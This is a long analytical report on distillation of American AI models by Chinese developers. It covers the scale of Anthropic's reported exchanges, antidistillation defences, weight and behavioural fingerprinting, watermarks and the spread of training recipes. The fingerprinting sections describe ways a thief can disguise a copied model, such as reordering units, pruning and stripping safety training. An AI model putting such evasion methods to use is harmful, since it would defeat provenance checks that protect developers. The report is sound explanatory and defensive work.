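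Distillation probably helps most when a developer enters a field where it is weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American developers were far ahead. A rival could get started by writing some physics problems, collecting a frontier model's solutions and training on them. To come anywhere near the best Chinese models, it would then have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, which Lambert calls "a ton of work".

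### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic's February 2026 report gave the number of exchanges for each of the three companies it accused. Lambert converted these numbers into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each company and compares the results with the sizes of two training datasets. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the AI company Miraflow. Lambert's team used a set of 20 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune (train further after pretraining) its open model Olmo 3.

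| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, in billions | Share of K2's training text | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.01–0.02% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 | 0.2–0.5% | 1.7–4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 | 0.8–2.1% | 6.5–16 |

These amounts are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so none of the three companies could have got its model's general knowledge of the world from Claude this way. But Moonshot's and MiniMax's amounts are large for fine-tuning, which does a lot to determine how a model reasons and uses tools. Anthropic says both companies concentrated on coding and on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model, but he didn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' achievements.

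He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. Even his token estimate may be too high for DeepSeek, because a request to grade an answer probably uses far fewer tokens than a long coding session.

The counts could be too low or too high as a measure of copying. They leave out anything Anthropic failed to catch, and OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that February. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. But a long coding session resends much of the same text at every step, so many of the tokens may be repeats. Lambert adds that most distillation uses a model to clean and refine data the developer already has. That can take many tokens to produce a few good ones.

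### The September advisory

The American government makes a much stronger claim than Lambert. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation was "the critical core" of six Chinese companies' work, not a supplement to it. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is poor evidence for this. The agencies cite billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which is in line with Anthropic's counts, and Lambert drew nearly the opposite conclusion from those counts. A company may also go to great lengths to get something that is useful and cheap but not critical.

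The advisory's lists of teacher models contain mistakes. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had released both V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which would explain some of the entries. But GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, too late to help train R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May. Both also came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind.

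Other items on the agencies' list have similar problems. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher of MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, a later update could explain this. They also include GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, but it is an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without a false account. Finally, they count MiniMax's use of Claude Code to write its own software. Anthropic has good reason to complain about a banned customer doing this, but it doesn't by itself transfer any capability to MiniMax's models.

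The campaigns could still be real despite these errors. Anthropic had traced accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot months earlier, and the agencies may have evidence that they can't publish. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's embassy denied the accusations. But the agencies listed GPT-5 among R1's teachers, which shows that they hadn't checked carefully which data went into which model, and a claim about the "critical core" of a company's work depends on knowing that.

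### Kimi K3 and the 37 days

The most disputed case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moonshot unveiled K3 37 days later, on 16 July, and said that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5 (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). The September advisory repeated the charge and called the amount of Fable data "significant".

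*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July. It also quotes several AI experts who complained that the officials had offered no evidence. But Fable had first gone on sale on 9 June. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone on 12 June, and it came back on 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days in total to use it.

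Eighteen days is enough time to collect a lot of data. Lambert says a fine-tuning set typically has around a million prompts, which would be about 55,000 a day. Anthropic once found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts. A network that size could reach the daily total with fewer than three prompts per account.

Using the data is slower. K3 has 2.7 trillion weights, and Moonshot must have finished nearly all of its pretraining before Fable existed. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers only in the last weeks, and would then have had to fine-tune on them, repeat at least some of its reinforcement learning and test the result. Lambert concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

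Kratsios and Lambert could both be right, because Kratsios made a claim about what Moonshot did and Lambert made one about how much difference it made. Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers in June and July, used some of them at the end of K3's training, and gained very little. Older Claude models, which Moonshot had been querying since at least mid-2025, had far more time to affect K3. A model that Moonshot began to fine-tune in the autumn would be a better test of Fable's value as a teacher.

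### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results on 17 November 2026 (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). It found that distillation from American models has spread in China from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese firms sell software that automates it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

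Most of the projects Reuters describes are small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. GPT-4o was then nearly two years old, so these researchers evidently didn't need the best available teacher.

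A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can train on the answer to one expensive query as often as it likes. Reuters agreed with Toner that distillation can't copy a whole model or remove the need for computing power, but found that it helps developers put selected skills into smaller, cheaper models. Even the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

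Published papers reveal little about how companies train their best models, since a company that uses fake accounts has no reason to write about them. Reuters relied only on sources, who disagreed. An American official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its own answer, but the experiments fit the second account better.

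### Hiding the reasoning

If distillation depends on traces, the obvious defence is to withhold them. OpenAI has never shown customers the full traces of its reasoning models by default. Google showed Gemini's at first but quickly stopped, which Lambert thinks was probably out of fear of distillation. He says the rest of the data is very hard to train on without the traces. He also thinks copiers have extracted traces from models that are supposed to hide them. As a sign of this, he cites Chinese models that sometimes tell users they are Claude.

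Hiding traces prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer. Many developers show a summary instead, but Hartman and colleagues point out that summaries can contain invented steps and leave out important ones. Because R1 and other open-weight models show their traces to everyone, hiding traces protects only what a closed model can do that the best open ones can't.

### Spotting the accounts

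Developers also try to detect copying as it happens. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily produce as many. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. For example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same skill. The September advisory suggests other signs, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and subscriptions that are used far more than expected for their price.

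This works to some extent. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax still got 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic says that when it bans one account in these networks, a new one replaces it.

Honest customers face stricter identity checks, which Anthropic has introduced for students, security researchers and start-ups because copiers often posed as them. They also risk being wrongly flagged. If a developer had 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 would be affected, a little under half the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found, though customers who were wrongly banned could appeal.

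### Spoiling the answers

The agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make them less useful as training data. Stan notes that altered answers would also reach customers whom the developer had wrongly suspected. Those customers couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know their answers had been altered.

The best-known technique is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the copier's student. It makes two versions of the stand-in, one nudged to be slightly worse at its task (θ₊) and one nudged to be slightly better (θ₋). For each possible next token y, given the text so far x, it then compares how likely the two versions consider that token:

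Δ(y) = [log p(y | x; θ₊) − log p(y | x; θ₋)] / 2ε

where ε is the size of the nudge. A high Δ marks a token that a worse student would favour, so training on that token should push a real student in the wrong direction. The teacher adds λΔ(y) to the logarithm of its own probability for each token, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token as usual. The number λ sets the strength of the defence.

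This can also worsen the answers that honest customers get. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and λΔ is 1 for the second token and 0 for the others. The new probabilities are about 40%, 54% and 7%. The second token is now the most likely, although the teacher originally gave it half the probability of the first.

The damage is visible in long traces. Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense words and loops. DOGe, a rival method that retrains the teacher's final layer, produced more fluent traces, but they abruptly changed the subject. A copier can use a small model to flag such traces, then discard them or ask the question again. According to the September advisory, Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures.

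Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the trade-off for models that sort images into categories, not for language models. They argue that a defence has to reduce the student's accuracy more than the teacher's, since otherwise the developer might as well sell a worse model. Antidistillation sampling failed this test. On one standard image set, a moderate setting lowered the student's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the teacher's by 12.2. Their version limits the change to each answer so that the teacher's first choice always stays first. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points.

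| Image set | Student's loss under ADS-C | Teacher's loss under ADS-C | Teacher's loss for the same effect under the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | 0 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.4 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.3 | 0 | 22.2 |

Altering a model's probabilities to prevent copying doesn't affect users who look only at the top answer, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how sure the model is. A copier can also ignore the probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh found that student models trained on the top answers alone did up to 29.7 points better than those trained on the altered probabilities, so a sensible copier would use the top answers. Most people who distil language models see only text, so they never had the advantage this defence removes.

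Hartman and colleagues' own method, TARS, does apply to language models. After the teacher has finished, it deletes some of the thought anchors from the trace, beginning with sentences that express doubt, make plans or check earlier work. The final answer stays the same, and the rest of the trace still reads normally. Hartman and colleagues report that this consistently made students worse on three sets of reasoning problems. Their largest teacher had 12 billion weights and their largest student 3 billion, so it is hard to say what would happen with models hundreds of times bigger. A student that went on to reinforcement learning might also recover some of what it missed. Honest readers also lose the sentences that point out the model's mistakes, which may be the ones they most need.

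Another 2026 method, LADS, exploits the copier's need for many accounts. Normally, accounts that ask similar questions get different answers, and that variety is useful for training. Under LADS, the accounts share the randomness that the model uses to choose its words, so their answers resemble each other and each extra account adds less. A customer with one account wouldn't notice a difference. This seems a more promising direction because it mainly affects people who behave like copiers. Other evaluations that Hartman and colleagues cite found that the success of such defences varies with the task, how much data the copier can collect, and how many queries it can make, which for the companies in Anthropic's report was millions.

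### Z.AI's late model

Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is the most direct public evidence so far that the safeguards slow developers down.

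The evidence that the safeguards caused the delay is still thin. Two people confirmed the delay, but only one blamed the safeguards, and only in part. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built its previous release, and a jump of that size can cause delays even without Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards. On 23 November, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, the safeguards hadn't stopped Z.AI from making progress.

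New American limits on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, make the delay harder to interpret. Z.AI had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same source said that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. From now on, a Chinese model could be late because of the chip limits or because developers are protecting their answers. A shortage of chips also makes distillation more valuable, so each measure changes the effect of the other.

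Comparing companies might help separate the two. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot more than large technology companies, which have their own data from phones and video services. If the independents fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance over the next year, the safeguards may be part of the reason. But the large companies probably also have more chips in China to fall back on, which could explain some of the gap.

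## Whether an altered copy can be recognised

When a stolen or distilled model goes on sale, the original developer can make little use of the law unless it can show where the model came from. The seller is unlikely to offer the original file unchanged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on tracing models, lists common ways to alter weights, including fine-tuning, pruning (removing the less useful parts), quantization (storing each number less precisely) and reordering. These can preserve a model's main abilities while hiding its relationship to the original. Someone could also merge the model with another by averaging their weights, or distil it into a network of a different design, which would contain none of the original weights.

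### The same network in a different order

Reordering is the simplest case. Take a small network that turns an input x into an output y:

y = W₂ s(W₁x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and s is a fixed function that the network applies to each hidden unit separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden units. One unit multiplies the inputs by 1 and 2 and adds the results to get 3. The other multiplies them by 3 and 4 and gets 7. Neither result is negative, so s leaves both unchanged. W₂ then multiplies the 3 by 5 and the 7 by −1, and the output is 15 − 7 = 8.

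If someone then swaps the two units, along with their weights in W₂, the units give 7 and 3, W₂ multiplies them by −1 and 5, and the output is still 8.

The same thing works for any number of units. If P is the table that reorders them, the new weights are PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ puts the units back in their old order. Because s treats every unit separately, reordering before s has the same effect as reordering after it:

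W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂ s(W₁x)

Someone who copies a network can reorder the hidden units in its feed-forward layers, moving each unit's weights with it. The copy still gives the same answer as the original to every input, but a number-by-number comparison of the two files finds mismatches almost everywhere. Each feed-forward layer in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units. The number of possible orders for one layer has more than 53,000 digits, so an investigator can't try them all.

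A fingerprint is a measurable trait that shows which model another model was derived from. To be useful, it has to survive changes like this and be distinctive enough that an unrelated model scores low even if it has the same design.

### Comparing weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the reordering problem into a test. A developer normally starts training from random weights, and neither the random start nor the training favours any position among the hidden units. An independently trained model should therefore be no closer to the original than to copies of it with the hidden units shuffled. An investigator can make 99 shuffled copies with little computation. If the suspect model is closer to the original than to any of them, the p-value is 0.01, which means unrelated models would give such a result one time in a hundred.

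To get smaller p-values without making millions of copies, the researchers matched each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checked whether the matched units were in the same order. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the original.

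A thief can defeat that version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust one. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and both must be shuffled in the same way or the model stops working. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once from each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be, and they were close to zero for every related pair. It also recognised a model after the researchers had rebuilt any one of 32 layers from scratch.

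Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables in which two models store a list of n numbers for each token. They look for the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. For unrelated models, this rotation is effectively random. If one model descends from the other, it is usually close to a plain reordering, or to no change at all. A score c, which can be at most n, measures how close it is, and the p-value is roughly

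p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for all the orders the test could have picked. In one experiment, the researchers gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. The result was n = 896 and c = 325.9, which makes n! about 10^2,258 and the other factor about 10^−23,063, so p is about 10^−20,800.

A number like that rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show which model came first. Neither method can tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu, the model leaked from a Mistral customer, was related to Meta's Llama 2. Another model that matched Miqu might have come from either company's weights. The owner would also need dated records to show that its model came first.

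The tests can sometimes show how someone altered a model. Zhang and Goldstein worked out that the makers of SOLAR-10.7B had stacked the last 24 layers of Mistral-7B on top of its first 24, which matched the makers' report. A judge might find such a reconstruction easier to follow than a tiny probability.

Reported error rates vary widely. On LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins, Zhang and Goldstein's method made no mistakes. Two other methods, set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, caught only 37% and 63% of the related ones. In *AWM*, Zeng et al. (2026) also report a perfect score on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. However, a method with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still produce no false alarms in 90 pairs, and that rate would be a problem for anyone checking hundreds of models.

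These collections also consist largely of models whose makers had no reason to hide where they came from. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that heavy pruning made some weight-based fingerprints collapse but hardly changed its own, which uses a model's attention patterns. Zhang and Goldstein say some combinations of changes might escape their method. But crude damage wouldn't help a thief much. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the original numbers to one model's token table, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about chance level, while the match was still at 99% of its maximum.

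*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify copies of a model by the internal pattern that appears when it refuses a harmful request. The pattern survived fine-tuning, quantization and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. A criminal who stole a model to use for hacking would want to remove that training, so the fingerprint is least dependable on some of the most dangerous copies.

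The larger difficulty is that all of these methods require access to the suspect model's internals, and a company that sells only the model's answers won't hand over its weights unless a court orders it to.

### Working from answers alone

Anyone can question a model that is on sale, but similar answers are poor evidence of shared weights. Zhu and colleagues found that some independently trained models had word probabilities closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, even though Code Llama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which unrelated models gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Cisco's *models dont have passports* adds that models can resemble each other because they share training data, a teacher model, or a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

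Researchers have tried to find traits in the answers that are harder to change. *Stemma* (2026) reports that many earlier fingerprints depend on particular responses, which can shift when a company changes the prompt or retrains the model. Its method looks for finer structure in how a model chooses between answers, and it separated related from unrelated models more consistently than the earlier methods did. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises how most methods decide on a source. Some use a threshold that worked on past examples, while others always pick the most similar model from a list, which gives a wrong answer when the real source isn't on it.

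*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test, with exact p-values, of whether a suspect model descends from the owner's model. The test does not require access to the suspect's weights. Language models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If the suspect shows this pattern for the owner's training data, in the random order the owner used, it probably descends from the owner's model, because an independently trained model would not be expected to reflect that order.

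To test whether a suspect model is an altered copy, the owner needs its own training data and either a large amount of text generated by the suspect model or the money to retrain several models. The owner can run the test privately, but to convince a court it would probably have to let the other side's experts examine the training data, which is also a secret.

### Watermarks that carry over to a student

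Tests on weights don't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student model that learned only from a teacher model's outputs as independent because it started from its own random weights.

A developer can instead put a watermark in its model's answers. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above the average, which should happen by chance less than once in a billion texts.

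Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student can pick up the same slight preference, which the owner of the key can then test for. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text carried the watermark. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in the most realistic conditions.

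Further training can weaken the trace. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models lost a watermark when they were trained further on ordinary text, and that they needed a great many examples to learn the least noticeable kinds. If a company uses distilled answers only to get started, then does months of its own reinforcement learning, its model might carry a much fainter trace than the students in these experiments.

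A watermark also shows what text a student model was trained on, but not how its developer got that text. If ChatGPT's answers had carried a watermark in 2023, Vicuna might have picked it up from conversations users had posted. A student model that learned a watermark could pass it on to models trained on its output, whose developers might never have opened an account with the original developer.

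### What an owner can hope to prove

The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the original survives and whether the owner can inspect the suspected copy's weights. The table roughly ranks the cases from easiest to hardest.

| Suspect model | Evidence from its weights | Evidence from its answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Conclusive, from a simple file comparison | Strong, given enough answers |
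| Copy with reordered units | Conclusive, from a test that allows for reordering | As strong as for an exact copy |
| Fine-tuned copy | Very strong, even after hundreds of billions of tokens | Moderate, and weaker the more its behaviour has changed |
| Heavily pruned or rebuilt copy | Strong with some methods, while others fail | Moderate to weak |
| Student of a watermarked teacher | None from tests of shared weights | Good at first, weaker after more training |
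| Student of an unmarked teacher | None from tests of shared weights | Weak |

An owner is therefore in a good position against a thief who publishes the stolen weights, but a much worse one against a thief who keeps them on a private server. Its position is worst against a competent distiller, where its own records of suspicious accounts are probably better evidence than anything in the student model.

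### Disputes over where a model came from

In June 2024, a complaint on GitHub accused the makers of Llama3-V of taking work from MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators tested Llama3-V by showing it rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones and checking whether it could give the corresponding modern characters. Few developers would have trained a model to do this, so a correct reading was much stronger evidence of copying than a similar answer to an everyday question. The test didn't require comparing weights, but an owner can use this approach only if its model can do something that other models can't.

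A fingerprint was much more central to the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model. On 4 July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made Pangu by enlarging Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and training it further. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer and compared the resulting profiles. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

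Yoon and colleagues called this compelling evidence, which was too strong because some pairs within the Qwen family scored up to about 0.9 and they compared only twelve models. The paper is also careless in places, giving Pangu's claimed training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. But the method has since done well on LeaFBench, where it identified 99% of related pairs when set to flag 1% of unrelated ones, so their result deserves to be taken seriously.

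Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

Other evidence suggested, but did not prove, that Huawei derived Pangu from Qwen. Zhang (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that Huawei's released code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". That suggests Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but it could still have trained its own weights. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news. In early 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin".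 Huawei could do more to answer the charge by letting outsiders examine saved copies of the model from the beginning of its training.

Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so the argument was about credit and honesty more than secrecy. The same was true when Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi and asked for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. In a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

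Cursor's admission established which model Composer 2 was built on, and Moonshot's statement settled whether Cursor had permission to use it. A fingerprint could have helped only to identify the base model, and even that might have been difficult. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much as the base, far more than the further training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. However, much of that computing power may have gone into generating practice attempts, which doesn't change the weights.

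The case also shows how a model's capabilities can come from another model indirectly. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. If Kimi K2.5 was distilled from Claude, Composer 2 may have some capabilities that originated in Claude. Even a perfect match between Composer's weights and Kimi's would not be evidence of this.

### Rewriting leaked code

Ordinary software can be altered in the same way. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let outsiders recover the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak. The leak exposed more than 512,000 lines of code, and people had made over 40,000 copies of the project on GitHub before Anthropic took it down. The code was for the program customers run on their own computers, so the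 leak did not include Claude's weights.

*Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, an article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes claw-code, a rewrite of Claude Code that was still online when the article was published. Companies have long rebuilt rivals' software without copying its code, typically by having one team describe what a program does and another write a new program from that description. This used to take months. According to the article, a programmer can now give an AI agent the original program's tests and have it rebuild the program's logic overnight, and no court has yet ruled on the practice.

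Anthropic would have little trouble connecting a public rewrite to a leak from days earlier, but would find it much harder to connect a program that a competitor released a year later, in another programming language, after quietly studying the same files.

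## How fast training recipes spread

A company that builds its own model with a rival's training method leaves no copied weights or code for anyone to recognise. It can learn the method from people who change jobs, from published papers and from suppliers that both companies use. It can also work the method out for itself.

### People who change jobs

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such agreements since 1872, and since 2024 it has applied the same rule to those signed in other states. Courts in some other states let an employer block a move because the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the former employer's secrets, but California courts have rejected this doctrine. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic, in the same city, on Monday.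 To sue the new employer, the old one needs evidence of wrongdoing beyond the move itself, and xAI lacked such evidence in its case against OpenAI.

English courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Former Google DeepMind employees told Business Insider in 2025 that six-month bans were common in London for people working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. A year is longer than most recent estimates of how far one public model leads another. Much of what these senior researchers know about a particular model will therefore be out of date when the ban ends, though their skill at running large experiments will last longer.

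Staff also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job moves and gossip probably spread recipes fastest among developers around San Francisco, several of which are already at the frontier, and more slowly to China.

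### Papers and suppliers

Google published the design of the transformer in 2017. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. Developers of open-weight models now publish much more than the leading developers do. DeepSeek, for example, has described a form of attention that needs less memory and the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. In 2026, Moonshot published experiments in which a new way of passing information between a network's layers matched the standard design with 20% less computing power for training.

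Epoch AI concludes that published methods don't particularly favour the companies that are behind, because a developer with ten times their computing power can apply the same improvements and keep its tenfold advantage. Publication may even favour the leaders, since they can read other developers' papers while publishing little themselves.

Open-weight releases also leave out a large part of the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. A rival can download such a model and study its design, but still has to work out which data to collect and in what proportions to mix them.

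Data suppliers know parts of their customers' training recipes. A company that hires experts to write training problems for several developers can see which subjects each one is paying for and how it wants the answers marked. When Meta bought 49% of the supplier Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with it. The theft from Mercor in 2026 exposed another supplier used by leading developers. Neither episode shows that a rival improved a model with what it learned, so it is hard to measure how much recipes spread through suppliers.

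### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It didn't reveal the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the reasoning traces, apart from a few published examples.

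Rivals therefore knew the result and the general approach. Many outside researchers guessed that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or that o1 searched through possible continuations as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported in its R1 paper that neither worked well. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the grading model. Search was difficult because a text can continue in an enormous number of ways.

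A simpler method worked. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem that has a checkable answer, and a program rewards the attempts that get it right. DeepSeek's algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

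Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs a large supply of problems that its model solves only some of the time.

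DeepSeek had published the algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. It mainly learned from OpenAI that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the expense. It also had a strong base model, V3, and the engineering to train it. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after o1, and on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it released R1 with its weights and a paper. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, though it calls that figure speculative.

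DeepSeek may have had more than 130 days, because Reuters reported in November 2023 on a mathematical reasoning project at OpenAI, then called Q*, which gave rivals ten months of rumours before the launch. American officials also say that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on OpenAI's answers. But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without worked examples, and that model came fairly close to R1 on contest mathematics, so DeepSeek had evidently mastered the central method itself.

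Several other developers released reasoning models within months. According to a rumour reported in the Epoch essay, Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, five months after that announcement. If the rumour is true, it spent most of that time on something other than working out the method, and the interval between two releases can greatly overstate how long a secret lasted.

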